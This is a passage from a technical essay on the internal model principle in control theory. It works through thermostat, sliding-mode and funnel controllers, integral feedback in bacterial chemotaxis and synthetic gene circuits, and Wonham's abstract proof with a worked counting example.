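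The oscillator in the last row is the term 0.1·s/(s² + ω²), which has the poles the linear theorem requires. The loop is stable with these constants, but the remaining error takes almost two and a half days to halve. Better constants for the integrator and oscillator, with K still at 400, bring the error close to zero within a day.

Exact regulation requires the oscillator's period to match the disturbance's. A 23-hour period would leave a swing of 0.035 degrees, although this would satisfy anyone living in the room. Adaptive designs can relax the requirement. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* cites 2014 work by Chen and Huang on controlling the orientation of a rigid body when the disturbance's frequencies are unknown.

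Outdoor temperature doesn't follow a perfect sine wave even when every day is the same. If it also has a 12-hour component of 1 degree, the thermostat with the 24-hour oscillator still lets through a swing of about 0.06 degrees. A second oscillator would remove this, and each further harmonic would need another. Repetitive control handles all the harmonics together by using a time delay as the internal model. In effect, the delay stores the controller's output over one full period and plays it back with corrections, so a thermostat with such a delay would contain something close to a recording of yesterday's heating. *Integral Sliding-Mode Control with Internal Model* (Incremona, Mirkin and Colaneri, 2021) explains that an ideal delay covers every signal with that period but normally makes the loop impossible to stabilise. Engineers therefore add a filter, which leaves small residual oscillations.

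A simple experiment shows which of the feedback controllers contain an internal model. After each loop settles, the experimenter disconnects the indoor sensor and feeds the controller a constant error of zero. The proportional controller's output drops to zero at once. The integrator keeps supplying 2,000 watts, and the oscillator keeps adding and subtracting 500 watts in step with the outdoor temperature. The room stays at 20°C as long as the weather pattern and the room don't change.

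### The on-off thermostat

Suppose a 4,000-watt furnace comes on when the room cools to 19.5°C and goes off when it warms to 20.5°C. At 0°C outside, the room warms or cools by about 0.002 degrees per second, so each half of the cycle takes about 500 seconds and the furnace runs half the time. At −5°C it runs for 667 seconds in every 1,067, or 62.5% of the time. Its average output is 2,000 watts at 0°C and 2,500 watts at −5°C, the same as the integrator supplies.

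No part of the thermostat stores or calculates these averages. Its only memory is whether the furnace is on or off. The timing comes from the room, which takes longer to warm on a colder night and less time to cool. If someone disconnected the sensor and fed in a constant reading of 20°C, the furnace would remain in its current state, on or off, forever.

The linear theorem doesn't cover Kennaway's thermostat. Its switch is not a linear component, and its error doesn't tend to zero, so there is no exact regulation for an internal model to explain. The theorem therefore neither requires the thermostat to contain a model nor rules one out, and the thermostat is not a counterexample to the principle. The general version of the principle and the beliefs an observer could attribute to a thermostat are separate questions.

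The on-off thermostat does well by everyday standards, keeping the room within half a degree of the set point day and night until the outdoor temperature falls below about −20°C and the furnace can't supply enough heat. The proportional controller with K = 400 has an average error of 4 degrees. A controller without an internal model may be accurate or inaccurate, but it does not reach zero error in the way the theorem describes.

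### High gain

A thermostat without memory must leave some error, change its output abruptly at zero error, or use a rule that changes over time. Suppose its output depends only on the current error, u = f(e), where f is continuous and stays the same over time. As the error approaches zero, the output approaches f(0). But holding the room at the set temperature takes 2,000 watts in one spell of weather and 2,500 in another. Since f(0) can't equal both, the error can't vanish in both kinds of weather.

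High-gain control leaves a small error. At K = 19,900 the steady error is 0.1 degrees and the daily swing is 0.025 degrees. The designer does not need to know the period of the disturbance, because high gain reduces the effect of all slow disturbances.

But the controller also amplifies everything else in the measurement. If the sensor reading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the heat output changes by almost 2,000 watts. Delays also limit the gain. If the heat takes one minute to respond to a change in the room temperature, the loop becomes unstable when K exceeds about 26,000 watts per degree, so the steady error can't get below about 0.08 degrees.

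Incremona and colleagues describe the internal model as a less demanding way to get high gain. An integrator's amplification increases without limit as the frequency of the error approaches zero, and a 24-hour oscillator's does the same as the frequency approaches one cycle per day. The loop therefore has infinite gain at the disturbance's frequency and moderate gain elsewhere. In exchange, the designer has to limit the class of disturbances and wait for the error to decay. On this view, the internal model and brute amplification do the same job and differ mainly in how much the designer can assume about the disturbance.

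### Sliding-mode control

Real heaters have a maximum output, so with K = 19,900, a 4,000-watt furnace runs at full power whenever the room is more than about 0.2 degrees too cold, and it is off above the set point. The proportional controller then behaves almost like an on-off thermostat. Incremona and colleagues describe sliding-mode control similarly, as a high gain followed by a limit on the output. A sliding-mode controller switches its action abruptly each time a chosen combination of the plant's variables changes sign, and the switching holds that combination at zero. For the room, the combination can be the error.

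An on-off thermostat switches the furnace more often as its two switching temperatures move closer together. If they are 0.05 degrees on either side of the 20°C set point, a cycle takes 100 seconds. At 0.005 degrees, it takes ten. In the ideal limit, the furnace switches infinitely fast, the temperature stays at exactly 20°C, and the average heat equals whatever the room needs at that moment. Control theorists call this average the equivalent control. In the plant that Incremona and colleagues analyse, the equivalent control is equal and opposite to the disturbance, whatever the disturbance's pattern, as long as the switching is strong enough to overcome it.

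The ideal version regulates exactly and has no integrator or oscillator. The linear theorem doesn't apply to it, because its rule jumps from 4,000 watts to zero at the set point. The argument about f(0) doesn't apply either, because it assumed a continuous rule. The required average power comes from switching around zero error, and the controller could not produce it from a constant reading of zero.

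No real furnace can switch infinitely fast, however. With a one-minute delay, the temperature overshoots the set point by about 0.12 degrees in each direction, and the furnace completes a cycle every four minutes. The error is again small but does not vanish, so the theorem does not apply. Wonham suggested in 2018 that his abstract version of the principle might extend to on-off and sliding-mode control, but left this for later work.

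This rapid switching, known as chattering, is the main practical objection to the method. The textbook chapter *Sliding mode control* reports that few engineers reproduced the robustness the theory predicts, and that many concluded the method was good in theory but unusable in practice. Researchers then developed many ways to avoid chattering. *Classic Sliding Mode Control From First Principles* (2017) points out a second limitation, which is that the unmodified method can't counteract disturbances that don't enter through the same channel as the control. This problem doesn't arise in the simple room, because the furnace and the weather act on the same air. It would arise if the furnace heated a tank of water that then warmed the air, because a draught would cool the air and not the tank.

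Engineers can also combine switching with an internal model. Lu's *Sliding-mode control based on internal model principle* uses a model to perfectly reject signals with known dynamics and sliding-mode control for robustness to signals with unknown dynamics. Incremona and colleagues simulate an electric motor under a periodic load. A repetitive controller performs well until they add five periods of random disturbance, which its internal model doesn't cover and may amplify. They then add a switching term for the random part. Because the internal model already handles the regular part, the switching can be much weaker, which reduces its drawbacks. The equivalent for the room would be an oscillator for the daily cycle and a small switching heater for opened doors.

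### Funnel control

The remaining option is a rule that changes over time. The simplest version increases the gain for as long as there is an error. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, work through an example in which the gain k grows at a rate equal to the square of the output x:

dx/dt = −k·x + d and dk/dt = x²

For a particular disturbance d that tends to 3, the output shrinks to zero like (1 + t)^(−1/3), while the gain grows without limit, like 3(1 + t)^(1/3). Their product tends to 3, which cancels the disturbance. The controller has no component that would hold the value 3 if the error were zero. It produces this value by multiplying an ever smaller error by an ever larger gain, which Berger and colleagues call impracticable.

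A common remedy is to choose a tolerance, λ, and let the gain grow only while the error exceeds it. The gain then stops growing at a finite value, and the error settles within the tolerance. But Lee and Trenn (2019) note in *Asymptotic Tracking via Funnel Control* that the designer cannot control how quickly the error falls, and that the gain never decreases, so it amplifies measurement noise even when the error is small.

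Funnel control, which Ilchmann, Ryan and Sangwin introduced in 2002, addresses both. The designer draws a boundary ψ(t) that the error must stay inside, usually wide at the start and narrower later. The gain depends on how close the error is to the boundary. One version for the room is

u = 1,000 · e / (ψ − |e|)

in watts. As the error approaches the boundary, the heat increases without limit and pushes the error back. With ψ fixed at 0.5 degrees, and ignoring the furnace's maximum, the error settles at 0.33 degrees when it is 0°C outside. Over the daily cycle it moves between about 0.30 and 0.36 degrees. The designer doesn't need to know the room's heat loss or the period of the weather, only a few structural facts, such as that more heat makes the room warmer.

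The funnel controller works only from current measurements. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2020), in *Funnel control of nonlinear systems*, acknowledge that this may seem to contradict the internal model principle. They contrast the controller with the Mississippi river pilot in Mark Twain's memoir, who steered by the shape of the river he remembered and not by what was in front of him. For a funnel of fixed final width, they answer that the principle concerns errors that tend to zero, while this controller guarantees only that the error stays inside the funnel.

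The harder case is a funnel that narrows to zero. Researchers had generally assumed that such a funnel would need an unbounded gain, and that tracking an arbitrary signal exactly was therefore impossible. Lee and Trenn proved otherwise by rewriting the rule in terms of the ratio η = e/ψ. For the room it becomes

u = 1,000 · η / (1 − |η|)

which gives exactly the same heat as before. When η is two thirds, the output is 2,000 watts, however narrow the funnel has become. The error can therefore shrink to zero along with the funnel while the ratio stays near two thirds and the heat output stays finite. Lee and Trenn prove that the ratio remains bounded away from 1 for a broad class of plants, provided that the disturbances are bounded and the reference signal and its rate of change are too. They assume no exosystem. In their simulation, the plant is dy/dt = 2 + sin t + u, and the input settles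 on −(2 + sin t), the ideal signal, which the controller has no component to generate.

Here, the ratio of the error to the funnel's width carries the information that an integrator would store. The error shrinks toward zero but stays informative, because the controller multiplies it by a factor that grows without limit. This requires a sensor of unlimited precision. Suppose the funnel for the room starts 1 degree wide on each side and halves every hour. After seven hours its boundary is at 0.008 degrees. If the thermometer reads in steps of 0.01 degrees, every measured error except zero is now outside the funnel, where the rule no longer applies, and a measured error of zero turns the heat off.

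Berger and colleagues reply to this case by pointing to the word "good" in the summary that every good regulator must incorporate a model of the outside world. They argue that a controller that multiplies an almost infinite number by an almost zero one is numerically ill-conditioned, and so isn't good. In their 2023 survey, they add that disturbances of arbitrarily small total energy can push the error out of such a funnel. These are sound reasons not to build the controller, but they defend the summary more than the theorem itself. Lee and Trenn's controller works for a whole class of plants, so it is robust to changes in the plant's parameters, as the linear theorem requires. The theorem doesn't cover it because it is nonlinear and changes its amplification over time, while the theorem is about linear controllers with fixed parameters. Lee and Trenn call the difference between exact and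 approximate tracking "only academic" once measurements are inaccurate.

With an internal model, the error can tend to zero without the funnel narrowing to zero. Ilchmann and Ryan (2006), in *Asymptotic tracking with prescribed transient behaviour for linear systems*, had already obtained exact tracking by putting an internal model in series with a funnel controller. *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* does the same with a funnel that keeps a positive width. In a simulation, the output of an unstable plant has to follow a constant plus a sinusoid, and the funnel narrows to 0.2. Without the internal model, the error stays inside the funnel but oscillates indefinitely, as does the gain. With a model of the constant and the sinusoid, the error tends to zero and the gain varies less. The error also stays further from the funnel's boundary, which makes the controller less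 sensitive to measurement noise.

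## A biological test: how bacteria adapt to chemical signals

Engineers developed the internal model principle for controllers they design, but its logic should also apply to controllers that evolved. The best-studied biological case is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cell swims in smooth runs separated by brief tumbles, which point it in a new random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, so it runs for longer towards the source than away from it. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

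If an experimenter mixes aspartate evenly into the water, the cells almost stop tumbling. Over the next several minutes, the tumbling rate returns to its old value even though the aspartate is still there, which is called exact adaptation. In control terms, the aspartate is a constant disturbance, and the error is the difference between the cell's tumbling signal and its usual level. The error tends to zero, so if the principle applies to cells, something in the bacterium should act as an integrator.

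### Two enzymes and a receptor

Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant. Each receptor is either active or inactive, and active receptors send the signal that makes the cell tumble. Binding attractant makes a receptor less likely to be active. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to receptors, which makes them more likely to be active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the methyl groups. Binding changes a receptor's activity at once, while methylation takes minutes.

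Earlier models produced exact adaptation by assuming that the reaction rates were finely tuned. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that no tuning is necessary if CheR always works at its maximum speed and CheB acts only on active receptors. In their simplest version, only methylated receptors can be active, and the number of methylated receptors, M, follows

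dM/dt = V_R − V_B·A/(K + A)

Here A is the number of active receptors, V_R and V_B are the maximum speeds of CheR and CheB, and K is the value of A at which CheB reaches half its maximum speed. The attractant doesn't appear in the equation and can affect M only by changing A. If V_B is larger than V_R, the activity settles at A* = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R), whatever the attractant concentration.

Suppose CheR methylates 100 receptors a minute, CheB can demethylate at most 300, and K is 2,000. The activity then settles at 1,000 active receptors. If a methylated receptor is active half the time, the cell has 2,000 methylated receptors. When attractant reduces that fraction to a fifth, the activity drops at once to 400, and CheB, with fewer active receptors to work on, slows to 50 a minute. The number of methylated receptors therefore rises to 5,000, a fifth of which is again 1,000. A cell with 20%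 more CheR would settle at 1,333 active receptors, but it would still return to that number after attractant arrived.

Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller model with several methylation sites per receptor. They randomly raised or lowered all of its biochemical parameters by a factor of two, and more than 80% of the altered systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied much more.

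Adaptation depends little on the exact form of the methylation and demethylation rates. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, a comparison of *E. coli* with *Bacillus subtilis*, describes a version in which CheR binds only inactive receptors. As receptor activity rises, methylation then slows and demethylation speeds up, so the two rates are equal at only one level of activity.

### Changing the protein levels in living cells

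In 1999 Barkai and Leibler, with Alon and Surette, published an experimental test. They used cells that lacked the gene for CheR and supplied the gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, with a chemical switch that let them vary the amount of CheR about a hundredfold. They then added a saturating dose of aspartate and measured tumbling from video, using 100 to 400 cells per measurement. They calculated the precision of adaptation by dividing the steady tumbling rate of unstimulated cells by that of stimulated cells that had adapted, so a value of 1 means exact adaptation.

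Normal cells had a precision of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.05. As CheR rose from about 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the steady tumbling rate roughly tripled. The precision stayed at 1, within experimental error, even at about 50 times the normal CheR level. It also stayed close to 1 when the amounts of the other proteins in the network changed.

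Another of their strains still adapted exactly, even though its CheB lacked the part that accepts phosphate. Active receptors normally cause the cell to attach phosphate to CheB, which speeds the enzyme up, and many researchers had thought that this loop produced exact adaptation. The result counts against that explanation and fits Barkai and Leibler's mechanism, in which the essential feedback is CheB's preference for active receptors. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiment measured tumbling, not methylation.

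### Methylation as an integrator

When A is close to A*, the equation for M is approximately

dM/dt = c·(A* − A)

where c is a positive constant. In the example above, a shortfall of 30 active receptors adds about two methylated receptors a minute. The methylation level is therefore an integrator, like the one in the thermostat.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified the mechanism of adaptation as integral feedback. They showed that it is built into the structure of the Barkai-Leibler model, and argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control. Barkai and Leibler had already found the mechanism by working from the biochemistry, so here control theory explained a known result rather than predicting a new one.

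### Sontag's theorem

Francis and Wonham's theorem is awkward to apply to a cell because it assumes a separate plant and controller and requires regulation to survive arbitrary small changes in the plant. For *E. coli*, those changes would include new direct links between the attractant and the motors, which would be difficult to test. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, dropped both conditions and assumed instead that the output reflects sudden changes in the input.

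The theorem concerns a system with one input u and one output y. Suppose that y tends to zero, and the internal state stays bounded, for every input in some class and from every starting state. An exosystem that keeps returning close to its starting state generates the inputs, as is true of constants and sinusoids. If the system also detects signals, then under two further technical assumptions a change of coordinates splits it into parts z₁ and z₂, with

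dz₂/dt = f(y, z₂)

The only input to z₂ is the output y, and z₂ can generate every signal in the class when y is held at zero, so it is an internal model.

Some extra condition is unavoidable, because a broken sensor whose output is always zero "adapts" to everything and contains no model. Sontag's condition is that the current input affects some time derivative of the output directly, and that its effect never vanishes. The first derivative of this kind has the form

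p(z₁, z₂) + q(z₁, z₂)·u

where q is never zero. The part z₁ consists of the output and its lower derivatives. If the output stays at zero, all of these are zero too, so u = −p(0, z₂)/q(0, z₂). Anyone who knew z₂ could then calculate the input, so z₂ has to change in a way that reproduces it.

This condition suits biology better than most engineering. Ideally, a driver using cruise control would never notice a hill, but a bacterium has to react to a change before adapting to it. The two technical assumptions hold for every linear system, but Sontag calls them quite strong for nonlinear ones. Weaker assumptions give weaker conclusions, such as that the split works only near one state, or that z₂ also receives derivatives of the output.

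The theorem also assumes that the output returns exactly to zero, which no experiment can establish. A measured precision of 0.98 ± 0.05 is compatible with an error of a few percent. Cells with only one type of receptor measurably lose precision at attractant concentrations as low as 10 micromolar. Theory also gives reasons to expect some error. *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* treats the Barkai-Leibler mechanism as a limiting case of ordinary two-way reactions, in which certain parameters or concentrations tend to zero or infinity. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. A later extension of Sontag's result shows that a system that detects signals and adapts approximately must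 contain an approximate model of its input.

### Integrators hidden by the choice of variables

A biologist who measured each molecule separately could miss the integrator. Sontag gives an example based on another model of *E. coli*, in which x₁ is the concentration of receptors without attractant, x₂ is the concentration of receptors with attractant bound, and u is the attractant concentration:

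dx₁/dt = a₁ − a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ − a₄x₁u

dx₂/dt = a₅ − a₆x₂ + a₄x₁u

The attractant directly affects both rates, so neither variable is an integrator. But binding only moves a receptor from one group to the other, and the term a₄x₁u cancels when the equations are added. The total, B = x₁ + x₂, follows

dB/dt = a₁ + a₅ − a₂x₁ − (a₆ − a₃)x₂

The right-hand side is the model's output y, the difference between the steady level of receptor activity and its current level. So dB/dt = y, and the total B is an integrator driven only by the error.

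A change of coordinates can even reveal an integrator in a system without feedback. In an incoherent feed-forward loop, the input reaches the output by two routes that have opposite effects. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions such loops as a way to adapt by a mechanism other than integral feedback. A simple linear version is

dx/dt = u − x

dy/dt = u − x − y

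After a step in u, the output y rises, but x slowly approaches u and cancels its effect. Although y does not affect x, subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(x − y)/dt = y, so x − y is an integrator, as Sontag's theorem requires.

This loop adapts exactly only because its two routes are equally strong. If the direct route were 10% stronger, y would settle at a tenth of u instead of zero. Sontag's theorem alone therefore can't distinguish integral feedback from a balance that happens to be exact. The 1999 experiment provides evidence to tell them apart, because large changes in the amount of CheR should have upset such a balance.

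### An integrator built into a cell

Building an integrator out of molecules is difficult because cells lose most molecules through breakdown or dilution in proportion to how many there are, so the stored value decays. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes a common solution in models, in which a saturated enzyme breaks the molecule down at a constant rate regardless of its amount.

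Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built a different design, the antithetic controller, in living *E. coli*. The cell makes one protein, Z₁, at a constant rate μ, and Z₁ increases the production of the regulated protein, X. The cell makes a second protein, Z₂, at a rate θX. The two proteins bind in pairs and inactivate each other. Each pairing removes one molecule of each, so it does not change the difference between them:

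d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θX

Again no single molecule is the integrator. If the system settles, X must equal μ/θ, regardless of the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Aoki and colleagues disturbed the system by switching on an enzyme that breaks down the regulated protein. Output stayed almost unchanged in cells with the controller, but in cells without the feedback it fell by more than 40% in most of the conditions tested. A second version of the controller regulated an enzyme the cells needed for growth. When the temperature dropped from 37°C to 30°C, the cells with feedback kept their growth rate, while the others slowed significantly.

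The controller rejected the first disturbance only over about a threefold range of output levels. Cell growth also dilutes Z₁ and Z₂. If this happens at a rate δ for both proteins, the equation for Z₁ − Z₂ gains a term −δ(Z₁ − Z₂), so the integrator leaks and a steady error remains. Simulations suggested that this error could be small in practice. Francis and Wonham's theorem assumes a fixed controller, so it does not cover this dilution.

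Aoki and colleagues also proved that when reactions happen at random, as they do in single cells, a molecular controller must include pairwise inactivation to robustly keep the average output of an arbitrary network at its set point. Without the randomness, other designs can work too. Their result is more specific than the internal model principle, which constrains the controller's dynamics but not its chemistry.

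### What the methylation level keeps track of

One integrator is enough for every constant attractant concentration, since, as *Regulation without calibration* (2025) points out, such a model can generate any constant signal. It does not remove the effect of a steadily rising signal, however, and chemotaxis depends on this limitation. *Description of chemical systems by means of response functions* gives a linear version of the Barkai-Leibler model:

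dX/dt = aY − bX + s(t)

dY/dt = 1 − X

X is the number of active receptors in suitable units, s is the signal, Y is the integrator, and a and b are positive constants. For any constant signal, X returns to 1. If the signal rises at a steady rate c, X settles at 1 + c/a, so the activity measures how fast the signal is changing. In this simplified model, a rising signal increases activity, as a repellent does, whereas an attractant decreases it.

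A cell swimming up a gradient meets a steadily rising concentration, which causes a lasting error that keeps its tumbling rate low. A second integrator could remove this error, as in the earlier example of tracking a ramp, but the cell would then lose the signal that guides it. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the integral feedback as a differentiator combined with a filter that smooths out fast noise, and treats perfect adaptation as a consequence of sensing change this way.

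The methylation level in Barkai and Leibler's model also doesn't identify what the cell has adapted to. The model cell adapts to any environmental change that affects receptor activity, so two chemicals with the same effect on activity lead to the same methylation level. That level contains no information about where the aspartate comes from, how it spreads through the water, or what concentration the cell would meet if it swam the other way.

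## The general principle and its assumptions

The linear theorem depends on transfer functions, and Sontag's depends on differential equations. Wonham (1976) proved a version that needs neither, for abstract automata, which are machines that step from one state to another. Wonham later restated it using only sets and functions. In this form the principle could apply to anything whose state changes step by step, so its assumptions have to impose the restrictions that linearity imposed before.

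### States, updates and a target set

Wonham describes the exosystem, the controller and the plant together with one total state x. An update map α takes each total state to the next. The exosystem also has its own update map, because nothing else affects it. The target set K contains the total states that count as successful regulation, normally those with zero error. A projection γ maps each total state x to the controller's state, γ(x).

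The theorem needs four hypotheses. Internal stability means that the controller and plant eventually forget how they started. From any initial state, the system enters a set A, the attractor, after finitely many steps and never leaves it. A contains exactly one total state for each exosystem state, and these total states follow one another in the same order as the exosystem states do. In the heated room with an integrator, for example, each steady outdoor temperature goes with one settled room temperature and one settled integrator value. (A real room only approaches these values. Wonham assumes a finite number of states to keep the argument simple.)

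Perfect regulation means that A lies inside K, so the error is zero once the system has settled.

Error feedback means that outside signals drive the controller only when the system is off target. Wonham's formal condition is that, for any two total states x and x̂ in K,

if γ(x) = γ(x̂), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x̂))

On target, then, the controller's present state determines its next state, whatever the plant and exosystem are doing.

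Detectability means that someone who knew all the rules but watched only the controller could work out the total state. Any two different total states in A must lead, now or later, to different controller states. The water tank with a float valve fails this condition because the valve ends up closed whatever the set point, and it has no memory that could differ between set points. But if the tank counts as part of the controller, the condition holds because the water level differs for each set point.

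### The proof

Wonham's later note omits the proof, but it is short. For any controller state c that occurs on target, choose a total state x in K with γ(x) = c, and define

α_C(c) = γ(α(x))

By error feedback, every choice of x gives the same answer, so α_C is an update rule for the controller alone. Since A lies inside K, every x in A satisfies

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x))

Reading off the controller's state and then updating it gives the same result as updating the whole system and then reading off the controller's state.

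Suppose that two total states in A have the same controller state. By the last equation, their controller states also agree one step later. The next total states are also in A, so the controller states agree at every later step. By detectability, the two total states must be the same, so each total state in A has a different controller state. Since A has one total state for each exosystem state, the controller's settled states match the exosystem's states one to one and follow the same sequence. The controller therefore contains a copy of the exosystem and must have at least as many states.

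Detectability comes close to assuming this conclusion. If a controller runs by itself when the system is on target, each of its states has only one possible future, so watching it for longer reveals nothing beyond its initial state. Watching it can therefore distinguish two exosystem states only if the controller's state already differs between them, which is the theorem's conclusion. How interesting the theorem is therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that real regulators meet its hypotheses.

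In many regulators, the controller's state must vary with the environment because the plant needs different inputs in different conditions. The heated room needs more heat in colder weather, and when the error is zero, the thermostat can get the right amount only from its own state, so that state must differ between kinds of weather. If two situations will always need the same heat, such as 0°C with an empty room and −5°C with five guests, the thermostat can treat them alike. Wonham allows for this by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges states that the controller never distinguishes. The theorem then shows that the controller contains a copy of the merged exosystem, which may be much smaller than the original.

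The theorem does not require a finite number of states. Hepburn and Wonham (1984), in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*, proved a counterpart for smooth nonlinear systems in which the error vanishes only in the limit. They consider a fixed plant, so their result doesn't conflict with the later proof that smooth, finite-dimensional controllers cannot in general be both exact and robust. It is also consistent with the earlier example of a plant that needed a third harmonic, because a controller's output can be any function of its states. The controller can hold a copy of the exosystem's oscillator in its states and calculate cos t + sin³ t from them.

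### A controller that counts to three

Let the exosystem count 0, 1, 2 and start again. If w is its present state and w′ its next state, then

w′ = w + 1 (mod 3)

where "mod 3" means that 3 counts as 0, 4 as 1, and so on. The controller's state c is also 0, 1 or 2, and its task is to equal w. To keep the example small, c is itself the regulated output, so there is no separate plant. The error is e = w − c (mod 3), and the controller follows

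c′ = c + e + 1 (mod 3)

Suppose w = 0 and c = 2. The error e = w − c is −2, which is 1 mod 3, so the controller moves to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is also 1 mod 3. The exosystem moves to 1 too, and the two stay equal from then on. The same happens from all nine starting combinations, because c + e always equals w, so c′ = w + 1 = w′.

All four hypotheses hold. The system reaches the three states with c = w after at most one step and stays there. In those states the error is zero and the controller follows c′ = c + 1, the same rule as the exosystem. If someone replaced the error signal with a constant zero, the controller would keep counting.

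The "+1" is the internal model that removes the controller's lag. Without it, the rule is c′ = c + e, a discrete-time integrator, which would match a constant exosystem exactly. But c + e equals w, so the controller always moves to the exosystem's previous number, and the error stays at 1. Żak's integrator also trailed its ramp by a constant amount.

The "e" term instead corrects errors, as the stabiliser does in the linear theory. A controller with the rule c′ = c + 1 has the same internal model but no feedback. If it starts one step behind, it stays one step behind, so the system isn't attracted to the target. Two accurate but unconnected clocks fail the hypothesis for the same reason. Too much correction also fails. With c′ = c + 2e + 1, an error of 1 becomes 2, then 1 again, and so on.

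If the exosystem starts counting backwards, the original controller has a permanent error of 1 because its internal model generates the wrong sequence, like an oscillator tuned to the wrong frequency.

### One step behind

Suppose the target changes instead of the controller, and K now consists of the states in which the controller is one step behind the exosystem, so that c = w − 1. The lagging controller, c′ = c + e, reaches this set in at most one step and stays there. Within K, each controller state occurs with only one exosystem state, so the current controller state determines the next, which is c + 1. Detectability also holds, so by the theorem this controller contains a copy of the exosystem even without the "+1".

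Yet the error signal drives this controller at every step, since the controller would stop counting if its error input were zero. Wonham's description of error feedback therefore doesn't match the formal condition. The description says that the controller is "externally driven only when state of S deviates from the target K", where S is the total system. The formula requires only that the controller's next state can be calculated from its present one. This is true whenever, on target, each controller state occurs with only one state of S, whatever signals the controller receives. Wonham's standard target, zero error, excludes the lagging controller, but the definition allows other targets.

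A defender could reply that a constant signal gives the controller no information. Measuring the error from the new target, as e* = e − 1, turns c + e into c + e* + 1, which puts the "+1" back in the rule. Whether the constant push comes from inside the controller or along the wire depends on where one draws the controller's boundary, as it did for the motorised radiator valve.

It is harder to defend the claim that a device contains a model if the device reads the exosystem directly. Suppose its rule is c′ = w + 1, which doesn't use its own previous state. This gives the same next state as c + e + 1 in all nine combinations, so the two devices have the same update map α, and any hypothesis stated in terms of α holds for both or for neither. The update map gives the next state but not which signals cause it. If the direct reader's input froze at w = 0, however, it would show 1 forever.

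### Robustness and error feedback

The two devices behave differently when the plant changes. Suppose the plant adds an offset b, which can be 0, 1 or 2, to the controller's state c, so that the output is c + b (mod 3). The error is now e = w − c − b. The controller with the rule c′ = c + e + 1 moves to w − b + 1, and the output becomes w + 1, which is correct for every b. The direct reader still moves to w + 1, so its output is w + 1 + b, which is correct only when b = 0.

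A robust controller in state 0 can be on target with w = 0, 1 or 2, depending on b. Its next state has to be 1 in all three cases, so it can't depend on w. The controller must therefore run by itself while on target. Here this follows from robust success, so we don't have to assume it.

Wonham makes the general argument in the same way. The exosystem, controller and plant have adjustable parameters, and the system must have internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability at every setting. Wonham also assumes rich parameter perturbation, which means that as the exosystem's and plant's parameters vary, the exosystem and plant states that accompany a given controller state range over all the possibilities. The controller's next state is the same for all of these states, so it depends only on the controller's present state. This establishes error feedback, and the earlier proof then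 gives an internal model at every setting.

Wonham calls the assumption crucial, and it is a strong one. A draughtier room or a weaker furnace changes only a few numbers, and need not produce every combination of weather and room state alongside the same thermostat state. Because Francis and Wonham's theorem is restricted to linear systems, it needs only arbitrary small changes to the plant's parameters. The changes to the exosystem are also restricted. Each one moves it to a neighbouring trajectory of the same dynamics, which excludes counting backwards. Wonham suggests that the "shape of the river" that Mark Twain's pilot learned is one such trajectory, which shifts as the river wanders.

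The general conclusion is weaker than the linear one in that it guarantees at least one copy of the exosystem, whereas a linear controller for two rooms needs a copy for each room. Robustness doesn't exclude the lagging controller either, because that controller moves to w − b, so its output is exactly one step behind for every b.

### A model of the whole loop

Baltieri and colleagues analysed Hepburn and Wonham's version to find what each assumption contributes. Their definition of a model, given earlier for systems without inputs, also covers systems with inputs. For these, a model is a pair of maps, one from the modelled system's states onto the model's states and one from the system's inputs onto the model's inputs. As before, updating and then translating must give the same result as translating and then updating. "Onto" means that every state of the model stands for at least one state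 of the system.

By this definition, a model of a system without inputs can't have inputs either. The exosystem has no inputs, but a controller normally receives a signal from the plant, so the controller as a whole can't be a model of the exosystem. The controller's behavior on target could be one, provided that the controller no longer responds to the signal.

Baltieri and colleagues begin with three assumptions. First, the exosystem runs by itself, the plant responds to the exosystem and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant. Second, the total system eventually enters the target set and stays there. Third, once the system has settled, the controller's next state doesn't depend on the plant's state. The third assumption is stricter than Wonham's formula because it covers every pairing of a settled controller state with a settled plant state, including pairings that never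 occur together. It excludes a direct reader that receives w through the plant, because from state 0 that device moves to 1 on a reading of 0 but would move to 2 on a reading of 1.

From these assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the controller models the whole settled system, which includes the exosystem, the plant and the controller itself. The modelling map is the projection γ. The integrator in the heated room fits this result, since its value represents the total correction the room needs and not the outdoor temperature alone.

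The proof is nearly immediate, because any part of a system that runs by itself is a coarse description of the whole. That description may be useless. Baltieri and colleagues call a model trivial if it and the rest of the system do not influence each other. The model's state then gives no information about the rest.

Baltieri and colleagues need a fourth assumption to get from a result about the whole system to one about the exosystem alone. They assume that for each settled exosystem state, there is exactly one settled total state. The controller's state is then a function of the exosystem's state, and the controller models the exosystem. In Wonham's version, this assumption is part of internal stability. Baltieri and colleagues find it strong and hard to justify in practice, and they regard the theorem about the whole system as the stronger result because it doesn't need this assumption.

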